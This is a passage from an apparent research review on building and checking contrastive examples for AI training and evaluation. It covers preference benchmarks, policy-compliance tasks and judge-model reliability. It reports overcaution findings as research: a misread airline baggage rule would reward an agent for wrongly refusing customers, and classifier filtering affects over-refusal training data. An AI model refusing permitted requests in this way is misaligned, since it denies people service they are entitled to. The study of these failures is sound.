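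Professional annotators looked at each of the 34,820 pictures and chose which of the two captions fitted it, or "both" or "neither". They chose the intended caption for 73% of the pictures overall, 79% of those generated from the original caption and 67% of those generated from the edited one. Le and colleagues suggest that keeping the two pictures alike may have stopped the generator from drawing some details of the edited caption. As with the house prices, requiring a small change probably made it harder to get the change right.

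Le and colleagues used the pictures to train CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When they left out the 27% that the annotators had labelled differently, the results barely changed. They conclude that the method doesn't need human checking when it is used to produce extra training data.

There are two good reasons not to extend this conclusion to preferences. Many of the bad pictures probably had different faults, such as a missing toy or an unrecognisable animal. A generator that gets a preference wrong repeats the same mistake, which is probably more damaging, as in Khan and Misri's test. Le and colleagues also judged the training by performance on ordinary photographs from other datasets, and a model could do well on those and still get the boundary between the contrasting pictures wrong.

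The wrong labels seem to have mattered more when the pictures served as a test. The model BridgeTower ranked the right caption first for 21.7% of all the pictures, but for 26.4% of those where the annotators had chosen the intended caption. Part of the increase may come from having fewer wrong captions to choose from in the smaller set. The rest of the increase suggests that the full test counted some reasonable answers as errors.

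### Situations where a preference should and shouldn't apply

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) is the study closest to stated preferences. It concerns assistants that remember what a user likes. A remembered preference can still be true but wrong to act on, for example when the user is buying a gift for someone else. Each test item keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation.

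In one item, the user thinks food is worth ordering only if it is mouth-numbingly spicy, and asks, "What should I order?" In the first situation, the user is choosing dinner for one at a noodle place. In the second, the user is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The preference should guide the answer only in the first situation, and the model has to infer this from the hiccups.

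GPT-5.5 wrote the requests and situations for 45 preferences about subjects such as food, films and daily routines. It also wrote four possible replies for each pair of situations:

- one that follows the preference
- one that departs from it and acknowledges doing so
- one that departs from it without comment
- one that answers an unrelated question

In 607 of the pairs, the first situation also mentions a circumstance that might seem relevant but isn't. Without such cases, a model could do well by ignoring the preference whenever the user mentions a complication.

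Each pair had to pass three filters. A program looked for faults in the text, such as replies of very different lengths or wording that gives away the answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, then checked that the preference applied in one situation and not in the other, and that the requests and replies made sense. Finally, Lu and colleagues gave a Qwen model only the request and the four replies, three times. If it picked the preference-following reply more than once, they discarded the pair, because that reply could be chosen without the preference or the situation. After filtering, 1,227 pairs remained.

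The last filter didn't remove every shortcut. When five models saw the situation but not the preference, they chose the reply that follows the preference in 30% to 40% of the first situations and 2% to 3% of the second. The difference was 28 to 37 percentage points, compared with 54 to 58 when they also saw the preference. Much of the score therefore requires only common sense about the situation, such as knowing that extra chillies are a bad idea for someone with hiccups, whatever the user likes.

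### What the audit of PairPref covered

Two annotators independently judged 200 pairs, or 400 situations, without seeing the generated labels. They agreed with each other on whether the preference applied in 99.25% of the situations. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.985:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The preference applied in about half of the situations, so two annotators answering at random in those proportions would agree about half the time. With *p*ₒ = 0.9925 and *p*ₑ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.985.

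Kappa can differ greatly from the raw agreement rate when nearly every answer is the same. The annotators also judged whether each request was natural and answerable, and they agreed 97.75% of the time, but their kappa was −0.010. Both said yes to almost everything. One rejected three requests and the other six, with none in common, so their agreement doesn't show whether they could recognise a bad request.

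The 99.25% is the agreement between the two annotators. They agreed less often with the generated labels, which both confirmed in 180 of the 200 pairs (90%). In 16 pairs, both annotators reversed the labels, saying that the preference applied in the situation where it was meant not to and didn't apply in the one where it was meant to. The other four pairs had no contrast that both annotators confirmed.

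The 90% figure describes a revised sample. Lu and colleagues revised 112 situations in 107 of the 200 pairs before the annotators saw them, but they tested the models on the 1,227 original, unrevised pairs. They therefore report the audit separately and say that it doesn't measure the correctness of the original collection.

The annotators confirmed the labels of all 93 unrevised pairs, but only 87 of the 107 revised ones. The result for the unrevised pairs is encouraging, since the models did see those. But they may be better than average, because Lu and colleagues left them alone. The original versions of the other 107 may have been better or worse than the revisions, and the audit can't show which.

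The replies matched the annotators' judgments less well. Both annotators accepted the reply that followed the preference in only 78.5% of the situations where it was supposed to be right, and both rejected it in 82.5% of the situations where it was supposed to be wrong. In 5% of the situations, neither annotator accepted any of the four replies. People can agree almost perfectly on whether a preference applies and still disagree about which answers respect it. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable rejections of poor replies.

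### Choosing a suitable reply and writing one

Lu and colleagues tested eight models in two ways. In the first test, the model chose one of the four replies in each situation. It succeeded on a pair if it chose the reply that follows the preference in the first situation and either of the two that depart from it in the second. Random choice would succeed on 12.5% of pairs. In the second test, the model wrote its own answers, and both had to suit their situations. Four of the models show the range:

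| Model | Chose well in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The two success rates aren't directly comparable. A written answer has to satisfy stricter conditions, and Lu and colleagues left out pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities, for example by suggesting one dish for eating alone and another for sharing. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored the written answers, and no person checked its scores.

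As a control, the same six models also wrote answers without access to the preference. Their average scores for using it in the second situation were between 8 and 16 out of 100, compared with 65 to 84 when they had access. This makes it unlikely that the scorer marked every answer as using the preference, so the tendency to overuse preferences seems real, though its exact size is uncertain.

In one item, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. The user's wristband has enough credit for anything in the first situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. When choosing among the replies, Claude Opus 5 picked the hand-poured coffee in the first situation and the house drip coffee in the second, as intended. When writing its own answer to the second, it began "Skip the urn" and suggested spending the credit on food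 and walking to another shop for a better coffee later.

The scorer counted this as a failure, and part of the advice is poor, because someone who can barely afford the urn coffee may not be able to afford a pastry. But it isn't clear that the user would want the urn coffee. A person who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well prefer none. GPT-5.5 wrote as if the preference gives way when money is short, and because the user was imaginary, nobody could ask whether it does.

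Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, investigated why models overuse users' preferences when they write. They tested four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters on existing collections of labelled cases. When asked only whether each preference applied, Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99% of those that didn't. But when asked to write the message, it scored 9.44 out of 10 for including those same preferences, where 10 is the worst.

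A model might make the right decision about which preferences to use and then fail to follow it when writing. To test this, Jang and colleagues had each model state its decision and then write an answer in the same response. Stating the decision reduced the overuse of preferences, but the decisions usually got worse. In the most extreme case, Ministral 8B correctly set aside 84% of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to decide, but 19% when it also had to write an answer. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, more answers followed a wrong decision than went against a right one.

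Jang and colleagues measured how strongly a model favoured "applies" when it made its decision, before it had written anything else. Instructions announcing that an answer would follow were enough to make the models favour "applies" more, but the models still distinguished suitable from unsuitable preferences about as well as before. Correcting for this bias reduced the overuse of preferences without much loss where the preference did apply.

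A generator might have the same bias when it labels and writes an example in one step, and would then draw the boundary of the preference too widely. Jang and colleagues didn't test generators, but asking for the label in a separate step, as Zhang and colleagues did, would be an easy precaution. If a generator is given the preference when it writes an answer that should ignore it, the preference may still affect the answer. C3PO avoids this problem by using the ordinary answers that the model being trained gives to near-scope requests.

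### A misread baggage rule

A detailed written policy makes misreadings less likely but doesn't prevent them. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) generates practice tasks for AI agents that handle customer requests. A language model lists the rules in a company's policy. The pipeline then uses details from a database of customers and bookings to write tasks in which a customer asks for something that a rule forbids, so the agent should refuse.

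Abichandani and colleagues checked the model's lists of rules by writing their own from the same policies. For an airline's policy, they found 32 rules and the model listed 40. Four of the model's rules were wrong, and it missed four of the 32. It did better on a shop's policy and a set of rules for using a phone, where it listed no wrong rules and missed only one.

One of the wrong airline rules in the model's list limited customers to the free baggage allowance for their membership level and cabin. The actual policy lets customers bring extra bags for $50 each, so any task built on the misread rule would reward the agent for refusing customers who are entitled to pay for another bag.

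The pipeline's checks can't detect this kind of error. They confirm that the customer and booking exist and that the agent can give the expected response, but they don't check whether that response is correct. The misread rule may not have been used in any tasks, though, because the comparison covered the full lists and the pipeline uses only the five rules it ranks as most important.

People also checked runs in which an agent had supposedly completed its task. They judged only six of ten airline runs and four of ten phone runs correct. In the others, the task left out necessary details, the success criteria were too loose, or the judge model had made a mistake. Training on such runs still raised the average scores of all six models tested on all three sets of tasks, though each test had only 10 to 15 tasks. As with the pictures, better scores after training don't prove that the examples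 were right.

### Whose judgment the labels had to match

The people in these studies compared the labels with different standards:

| Study | Who checked | What they compared the labels with |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three reviewers | A written rule and the evidence in the case |
| Chen and colleagues | Crowd workers | The ordinary meaning of two sentences |
| Le and colleagues | Professional annotators | What a picture shows |
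| Lu and colleagues | Two annotators | What seems appropriate in the situation |
| Abichandani and colleagues | The researchers | A written policy |

For most of these standards, careful checkers are nearly interchangeable. For example, anyone who reads the airline's policy can find the sentence about $50 bags and show that the extracted rule is wrong. The emoji preference is an exception, because there is no such sentence to settle whether it covers chat.

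*PairPref* comes closest to testing a preference, but its annotators judged what a sensible assistant should do for a user they had never met. Their near-perfect agreement suggests that they shared a sense of what is appropriate, or that most of the situations were clear. It doesn't show that a particular user would agree with them. For example, someone who loves very hot food might solve the hiccups problem by ordering two bowls, and the preference would still apply to one of them.

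None of the people who checked examples in these five studies held the preference behind the labels. Four of the studies involved no personal preference, and the users in *PairPref* were imaginary. People can label cases according to their own preferences, however, as participants did in tests of GATE, a method in which a language model questions people about what they want.

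## Studies in which models check the examples instead of people

Human checking is slow and expensive, so many pipelines filter their examples with a judge model, as Lu and colleagues did for their preference pairs. To find out what a judge model misses, researchers need examples that several people have already judged one by one. Few datasets include such judgments, and the best of these datasets cover grammar.

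### Grammatical pairs with public human judgments

Tang and Qu used the human judgments that Warstadt and colleagues had collected for *BLiMP*. The judges were crowd workers in the United States who described themselves as native speakers. They chose the more acceptable sentence in each pair and were paid $0.25 per five pairs. Warstadt and colleagues sampled five pairs from each set and kept the set only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four. This rule removed two sets, but a set could stay in the test even if most judges disagreed with the label on one pair in five.

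The public data covers 348 English pairs, with about 20 judges each. Tang and Qu added 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, with 12 judges each. They found that at most half of the judges chose the sentence labeled acceptable in 19 of the English pairs (5.5%) and 112 of the French pairs (6.6%). The label in such a pair isn't necessarily a mistake, because speakers of different dialects may disagree.

Three recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, then checked every pair in two ways. In the first, each model chose the better sentence, as the people had. In the second, it rated each sentence from 1 to 5 without seeing the other, and a pair counted as suspect if the intended sentence didn't get the higher rating. To compare the models with people, Tang and Qu drew panels of one, three and five from the human judges. They scored the panels and the models against the majority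 of the remaining judges, and repeated this 1,000 times with different panels.

| Checker (English pairs) | Agreed with the remaining judges | Rejected pairs caught | Flagged pairs that people had rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 26% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini, choosing | 95.3% | 9% | 36% |
| Claude, choosing | 94.0% | 20% | 26% |
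| GPT-6 Luna, choosing | 93.7% | 17% | 21% |
| Majority of the three models | 94.9% | 11% | 29% |
| Gemini, rating | 90.1% | 39% | 19% |

When the models chose between the sentences, they agreed with people more often than a panel of five did, but they caught less than half as many rejected pairs as one person did.

### How a checker can agree with people and miss the errors

Both results are possible because most of the labels were right. People supported 329 of the 348 labels, so a checker that accepted every label would agree with them about 94.5% of the time and catch none of the wrong ones. Gemini came close to doing this. When choosing, it flagged only two of the 329 supported pairs and caught about two of the 19 rejected ones. A single person caught about nine, but also flagged nearly 50 supported pairs, perhaps through inattention or an unusual dialect. Those false alarms lowered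 the person's agreement far more than the extra catches raised it. The large share of correct labels also explains how the generator that mislabelled 30% of its boundary cases still reached 98.5% agreement.

To avoid this problem when bad items are rare, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the share of good items that a checker accepts and the share of bad items that it rejects. A checker that accepts everything then scores 50%. Gemini's choices score about 54%, and a single person scores about 66%.

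The person can have this advantage without being good at spotting bad labels. On a rejected pair, at least half of the judges chose the sentence labeled unacceptable, so a judge picked at random has roughly an even chance of doing the same. One pair labeled "James is pleasant to flee from" acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" unacceptable. The judges split evenly, and none of the models' checks flagged the pair. The models followed the textbook more closely than the speakers did, so they couldn't show where the speakers disagreed with it.

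Rating the sentences separately caught more of the rejected English pairs (38% to 52%) but produced many more false alarms. Across the two languages, these checks flagged 5% to 23% of the pairs that at least three-quarters of the judges supported. Tang and Qu also showed the models the intended label and asked whether most native speakers would agree with it. At best, this worked about as well as one person.

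The English figures are uncertain because they depend on only 19 pairs, so catching 9% to 20% means catching about two to four. Before running the models, Tang and Qu planned to test whether the best model check did clearly worse than three people at finding rejected pairs. It did worse, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out a tie. On the French pairs, the choosing models caught 38% to 46% of the rejected labels, not far below the 50% that one person caught.

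The three models checked twelve items per request and were told to go with their first impression. None was its developer's strongest model. A stronger model with time to reason might catch more.

### The filter removed pairs that other models got wrong

Missed labels and false alarms would do less damage if they were random. To check this, Tang and Qu tested ten small open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on the same pairs. Using only pairs that people supported, they compared the models' accuracy on those a checker had flagged with their accuracy on those it had accepted. The main filter used Gemini's ratings, which had been best at finding rejected English pairs. On average, the ten models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the pairs it flagged than on those it accepted. All ten models were also less accurate on the flagged pairs under each of the seven model checks.

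For instance, 11 of 12 Quebec speakers preferred a sentence with the French word "copinages" to the same sentence with the English word "plugs". Six of the seven checks flagged this pair, and only two of the ten models tested preferred the French word. Deleting the pair would remove a case that people find easy but most of the models get wrong.

On the French data, the main filter flagged 426 pairs, but people had rejected only 85 of them and accepted the other 341. It missed 27 pairs that people had rejected. Deleting the flagged pairs still gave every model a higher score on the French test than deleting the pairs people had rejected, by 3.4 points on average. Across both languages, deleting the flagged pairs raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random made no difference.

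Perhaps any checker's doubts, human or not, would pick out the difficult pairs. Tang and Qu tested this by treating human judges as filters:

| Who flagged the pairs | How much harder the flagged pairs were |
|---|---|
| One person | 13.7 points |
| Three people | 21.7 points |
| Gemini, rating (main filter) | 19.5 points |
| Models choosing, alone or by majority | 27.5 to 32.2 points |

Much of the gap therefore seems to reflect ordinary difficulty. The main filter's gap was 5.8 points larger than one person's and about the same as three people's. The choosing checks give stronger evidence of a bias specific to models. They flagged about as many pairs as three people did, but the pairs they flagged were 6 to 10 points harder for the tested models. Tang and Qu added this comparison after seeing the main result, so it is exploratory.

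They then fixed the prompts, the main filter and the criteria for success before repeating the study on 756 Dutch pairs. The gap was 13.4 points, and filtering again raised scores more than random deletion did, though by only 1.6 points. The human comparison was less clear than in the first study. Pairs that one person doubted were 8.5 points harder, and only one of the seven model checks had a clearly larger gap. Average scores were also the same whether the model or people did the filtering.

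Filtering barely changed the ranking of the ten models, with at most two of the 45 pairs changing places. A developer could still use the filtered test to choose between models, but its scores would be too high.

This is probably because the checkers and the tested models learned from similar text and behave in similar ways. Warstadt and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 2019. The neural models they tested tended to do poorly on the same kinds of grammar, and resembled each other in this more than they resembled people. Neither study tested the cause directly.

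### Judging whether an edit changed the label

*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) examined a task closer to writing contrastive examples. Five models edited news articles to change their topic, film reviews to reverse their sentiment, and pairs of sentences to change whether one follows from the other. Fifteen judge models in total then labelled the edited texts. The measure was the *label flip rate*, the share of edited texts whose new label differs from the original.

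For the human standard, 90 native English speakers labelled samples of 45 edited texts from each generator, dataset and editing method. At least two people labelled each text, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55. If no label had a majority, the researchers chose one. The results for one generator, Qwen2.5-14B, show the pattern:

| Who judged the 45 edits | News topics | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
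|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 58% | 100% |
| The generator itself | 58% | 93% | 84% |
| A larger model from the same family | 69% | 98% | 80% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on the task | 27% | 87% | 73% |
| Phi4, from another family | 71% | 93% | 87% |
| Mistral-Large, from another family | 62% | 93% | 82% |

The judge models counted too many flips on film reviews and too few on sentence pairs. People found that 26 of the 45 film-review edits had reversed the sentiment, while the models counted 39 to 44. The paper describes the differences in its main table as the judge's rate minus the human rate, but they must be the human rate minus the judge's. People counted every edited sentence pair as flipped, so no judge could have a higher rate, yet all the differences for sentence pairs are positive. A film-review entry confirms this, since it gives the difference between a human rate of 62.22% and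 a judge's rate of 85.80% as −23.58.

Wang and colleagues grouped the judges by their relationship to the generator. Judges from another family that had no fine-tuning on the task were closest to people about twice as often as they were farthest. Fine-tuned judges were farthest from people about twice as often as they were closest. BERT labelled 95% of ordinary news articles correctly but counted only 27% of Qwen2.5-14B's edits as flipped, while people counted 84%. It may have learned in training to rely on clues that the edits left in place, as the film-review classifier relied on the word "horror". A model's accuracy on ordinary examples is therefore a poor guide to how well it judges edited ones.

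Even the best judges differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average. The main comparison appears to use the judges' rates on all the edits but human rates on samples of 45. On the samples alone, the gap is still about 20 points when the closest judge is chosen after the fact for each generator, method and dataset, so the difference in items explains little of the gap.

This gap reflects more than the judges' mistakes. People counted all 450 edited sentence pairs as flipped, across five generators and two methods. That is hard to believe given how often the annotators disagreed, and Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed the annotators. Any label other than the original also counts as a flip, so an annotator guessing at random among the three labels for sentence pairs would record a flip two-thirds of the time.

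Some edited texts had no correct label. To turn a baseball report into business news, one generator had the pitcher strike out "14 deals" and end a losing streak "in the stock market". A judge model's output linked the pitcher and teams to sport, but it labeled the text business because of the stock exchange. The text makes no sense under either label, and a better pipeline would discard it.

A judge model and human annotators can report the same flip rate without agreeing on individual texts. In one sample of 45 news edits, both counted 28 flips, but not necessarily the same 28.

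Wang and colleagues also trained a small classifier on 500 original texts plus edits labelled by the judge models. For news, its accuracy on ordinary articles rose from 76.6% to between 77.4% and 88.1%, depending on the generator and judge. Its accuracy on edited articles with human labels, which the added edits were meant to improve, fell from 30.7% to between 23.5% and 30.1%. Both changes occurred with all 35 combinations of generator and judge. Results on the other two datasets were mixed or better. All these models are much less capable than today's, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with current ones.

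### Judging answers to ambiguous requests

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, used newer judges on deliberately difficult cases. They collected 91 requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, because values conflict, the people affected disagree, or essential information is missing. In one, a form has a field for a film's "Initial Exhibition Date", but the film has separate dates for a festival premiere, a cinema release, an online event and streaming. The model should ask which date to use, or at least point out the uncertainty.

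Four models answered the requests, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash shared the work of scoring the answers as good, partial or failed. Three researchers then scored 50 of the answers without seeing the judges' scores:

| Kind of request | Answers | Judge matched the human majority | Judge's kappa | Researchers' kappa with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting values | 18 | 88.9% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
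| Disagreement among those affected | 18 | 88.9% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Missing information | 14 | 71.4% | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| All | 50 | 84.0% | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The judges did worst where the researchers agreed completely. They tended to reward an answer that added a caveat and then committed to one interpretation, while the researchers wanted the model to ask or hold back. The judges did this despite having a description of the proper procedure for each request and a list of common failures. The lower figure comes from a very small sample, with four disagreements in 14 answers.

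The same tendency would be harmful when a judge model checks examples of a preference. A generator might label a chat message to the boss "applies", with a plausible explanation. The best verdict is that the sentence doesn't settle the matter and someone should ask the person, but a judge that favours definite answers will probably approve the label.

### Letting a safety model decide what stays in the data

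*Safety for Whom?* used the same open safety classifier, WildGuard, to filter the training answers and to measure how often the trained model refused on both sides of the boundary. If WildGuard mistakes a half-hearted answer for a refusal, that answer enters the training data, and the test counts similar answers as successes.

WildGuard also checked a set of harmless requests with alarming wording, which the researchers had generated to teach the model not to refuse too much. The set covered 18 types, such as homonyms, historical events and political metaphors. WildGuard classified 157 of the 12,175 requests as harmful, and the pipeline deleted them. This removed 1.3% of the set overall, but 3.5% of the political metaphors and 6% of the statistics requests. Some of the deleted requests may have been harmful. If others were harmless, deleting them removed examples that could have taught the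 model not to repeat WildGuard's mistakes.

Filtering therefore moves the boundary in the data towards the safety model's own. This matters most when a developer wants a different boundary. Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier in the study, has an elections category that covers false claims about how voting works but not manipulative persuasion, the study's main subject. *Safety for Whom?* points out that methods which define safety as agreement with such a model can't express a distinction the model doesn't already make. The generator also helped set the boundary here, because it determined which political requests were harmful before WildGuard filtered the examples. WildGuard could only remove examples, so it couldn't add a kind of case that the generator had left out.

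### When a judge model is still useful

A strict judge works well as a filter if examples are easy to produce and losing good ones does no harm. In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026), GPT-5 filtered database questions, and people agreed with only 70% of its decisions in a sample of 30. Most of the disagreements were over good items that GPT-5 had rejected, and people found only two bad items among the 15 it had accepted. *RARE* (2026) found the same pattern with two strict filters for search questions. They caught 90% and 84% of the bad items in the sample, but about half of the items they rejected were good. The sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected items, so the filters would catch a smaller share of bad items if most items passed in ordinary use.

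This approach suits contrastive examples poorly, because the good items that a strict judge discards are often near the boundary. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a study of whether models can predict users' requests for edits, a model filter rejected 49 of 150 samples as borderline, but a person considered 28 of them clear. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them, since many will be valid and difficult for models.

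Models used this way can save much of the human effort. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) looked for suspicious patterns in many models' answers to existing tests. Of the items this method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. In Tang and Qu's French data, people had rejected only 20% of the pairs that the main filter flagged. How well this works probably depends a lot on the kind of error. Land traced the errors to causes such as mechanical labelling rules and mistakes copied from older datasets, which are likely to leave a clearer pattern than disagreement among speakers.

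Asking several models, or one model several times, helps less than it seems to. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated when several copies of one model voted on which of two answers was better. The correlation *ρ* was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for the stronger MiniMax models. A standard formula converts *n* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

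*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Five votes are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes when *ρ* is 0.95, and to 1.3 when it is 0.7. Different models should make less similar errors, but a majority vote of Tang and Qu's three models still caught only 11% of the rejected English pairs. Split votes may still help identify unreliable judgments. In *Edit Recommendation*, a second model judged whether predicted requests matched the real ones. It agreed with a person on 95% of items when its three votes were unanimous, but on only two of the four items where they were split.

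A judge can also estimate how many labels are wrong overall without identifying which ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the judge's acceptance rate with a small set of human labels. If the judge accepts a share *q*₁ of the good items and rejects a share *q*₀ of the bad ones, and accepts a share *p* of all the items, the true share of good items is

*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

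Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good labels and rejects 70% of bad ones. If it accepts 84% of the labels in a dataset, the true share of good labels is (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1), or 90%.

The correction becomes unreliable when a judge accepts nearly everything. Gemini's figures on the English pairs are roughly *q*₁ = 0.99 and *q*₀ = 0.09, which makes the denominator 0.08, so an error of one percentage point in *p* changes the estimate by more than 12 points. Such judges aren't rare. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models that checked feedback on high-school students' faulty programs recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A related correction based on a small set of human labels reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback to 1.2%, so the approach can work even with such judges if the human labels are good enough.

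Developers can accidentally make a judge too lenient by showing it mostly acceptances, and balancing the examples is an easy precaution. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the examples shown to a judge of answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than people's. When most were rejections, its rate stayed within 1.5 points of theirs.

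Model judges also agree with people more often when the question is simpler. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge model sorted replies to users who disagreed with a claim. It matched two people's shared verdict 44.9% of the time when choosing among four categories for what happened to the claim, and 85.2% of the time when deciding only whether the reply had kept or dropped it. A judge may therefore be better at confirming that an email is addressed to the boss than at deciding how a preference applies to the email.

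### From grammar and sentiment to preferences

None of these studies tested whether a judge model can check examples against one person's stated preference. The nearest evidence comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used models to clean up large collections of human choices between two answers. People largely agreed with the cleaned labels, including those the filter had reversed. But these labels reflect general preferences about which answer is better, which a model can learn from many people's choices. A judge given only the sentence about emojis has no such record of its writer's choices.

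The same arithmetic of agreement applies to preferences, but the figures for grammar don't. Bad labels may be easier to catch in grammar, where speakers mostly share the rules, than in preferences. However, the rejected grammar pairs were ones where speakers disagreed with each other, while a single person may have a firm view on every case.

The bias towards the models' own habits could do more damage when the examples illustrate a person's preferences. Suppose the person would allow emojis in chat, and an unusually careful generator includes a chat message to the boss labeled "does not apply". If the judge and the trained model both assume that chat counts as email, the judge will mark the label as wrong. Deleting the example removes the only one that could have corrected the trained model, and makes the remaining data look more consistent.

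A judge from a different model family might not share the generator's assumption, and Wang and colleagues' results support using such judges. But the judge still has to guess what the person would say about chat, so its disagreements with the generator are useful mainly for finding questions to ask the person.

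## Studies in which people help draw the boundary

A model that can't tell whether the emoji preference covers chat could ask the person. GATE, short for generative active task elicitation, is a method for doing this in a five-minute conversation. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested it and several alternatives with 388 people. Each person also labelled the cases the model had to predict, so the correct answers came from the person whose preference it was. This tests an intended boundary more closely than an audit by people who don't hold the preference. The model was GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still good.

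### Putting the questions to the preference's owner

Li and colleagues chose three subjects on which people differ: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. GPT-4 asked each participant one kind of question. Some participants labelled edge cases that GPT-4 invented, such as stealing bread from a large company to feed a family. Others answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enjoy articles about health, or open questions, such as what draws them to their hobbies. For comparison, other groups described their preferences in writing or labelled existing articles.

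| Method | What the person did | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Edge cases | Labelled cases that GPT-4 invented | 80 |
| Yes-or-no questions | Answered GPT-4's questions | 80 |
| Open questions | Answered GPT-4's questions at any length | 81 |
| Written prompt | Described their preferences in a paragraph | 86 |
| Random articles | Labelled existing articles | 30 |
| Varied articles | Labelled existing articles from many topics | 31 |

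Everyone then labelled a set of new cases. GPT-4 read each person's answers or paragraph and estimated the probability that the person would say yes to each case. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer, so an estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues also measured how the score rose from minute to minute, to credit methods that worked quickly.

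The participants disagreed enough to make the questions worthwhile. The average entropy of their answers to a test case was 0.77 bits, equivalent to a split of about 77% to 23%. With that split, a model that always predicted the majority's answer would be wrong for about 23% of people.

### What the questions achieved

Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written prompts in all three subjects, although the difference for stealing bread wasn't statistically significant. Overall, GATE beat written prompts in 6 of 10 comparisons on the final score, and in 7 of 10 when speed counted too. It's unclear why there are ten comparisons, since three kinds of question in three subjects would give nine. The paper plots the individual scores but doesn't list them.

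The best kind of question seems to depend on the subject. Open questions worked particularly well for articles. For email addresses, only the invented edge cases were significantly better than asking nothing, perhaps because people rarely think of odd addresses until they see one.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how mentally demanding their method was. They generally found GATE no harder than writing a prompt, and found labelling edge cases and answering yes-or-no questions easier.

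For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written prompts than with no information. This may be chance, but some people had described a rule they didn't hold. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted "user@domain.edu". A generator that followed the written rule exactly would have put .edu addresses on the wrong side of that person's boundary.

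People who wrote prompts also overestimated how much they had covered. They rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 on average before seeing the test cases for articles, and at 3.9 afterwards. For stealing bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

### Successors to GATE

*TO-GATE* (2025) trains a model to ask better questions by penalising questions that reveal little. It uses language models in place of users in both training and testing, and acknowledges that questioning real people could go differently. Li and colleagues had earlier found that simulated users predicted fairly well which methods would work best in the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not in the one about stealing bread. A simulated user also has its preferences written into its instructions from the start, so it is unlikely to behave like the person who wrote ".com or co.uk" and then accepted .edu.

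*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) worked with real users of an assistant that organises seminars by email. Before it contacts anyone, the assistant can rehearse with simulated speakers who make awkward requests. If a speaker asks to appear on Zoom and no rule covers this, the assistant stops and asks the user. An answer such as "Zoom is allowed" becomes a rule for later cases. On 100 test messages, the component that decides when to ask was right 93% of the time when given the existing rules and some examples, and 79% of the time without either.

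Ten people used the system on two consecutive days. One said that simulated requests for funding or a new date forced them to decide how to respond and to write rules for it. The participants became more willing to rely on the assistant, but nobody used a test like GATE's to check whether their new rules predicted their decisions in new cases. Long and colleagues also acknowledge that they wrote the simulated speakers' personalities, so the rules may partly reflect the researchers' assumptions about how speakers behave. Two organisers later used the system for three real events. They rehearsed with personalities based on the people they planned to invite, but still met situations that the rehearsals hadn't included.

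### Changing one feature at a time

GATE leaves the choice of informative edge cases to the model. Variation theory, from education research, offers a more specific guide. According to the theory, people learn a concept best when one feature changes while the others stay the same, as in a minimal pair.

Gebreegziabher, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Variation Theory in Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Optimized Active Learning*, used this idea to generate training examples. In active learning, a model's training data grows in rounds as a person labels more examples, and the early rounds are difficult because there is so little to learn from. Their method has four steps:

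1. A program finds patterns that the examples with one label share. From "The food was amazing" and a similar review, both labelled as being about products, it might learn the pattern "food", then any words, then an adjective.
2. GPT-4o lists phrases that fit the pattern but suit another label, such as price.
3. It rewrites the original sentence around one of these phrases.
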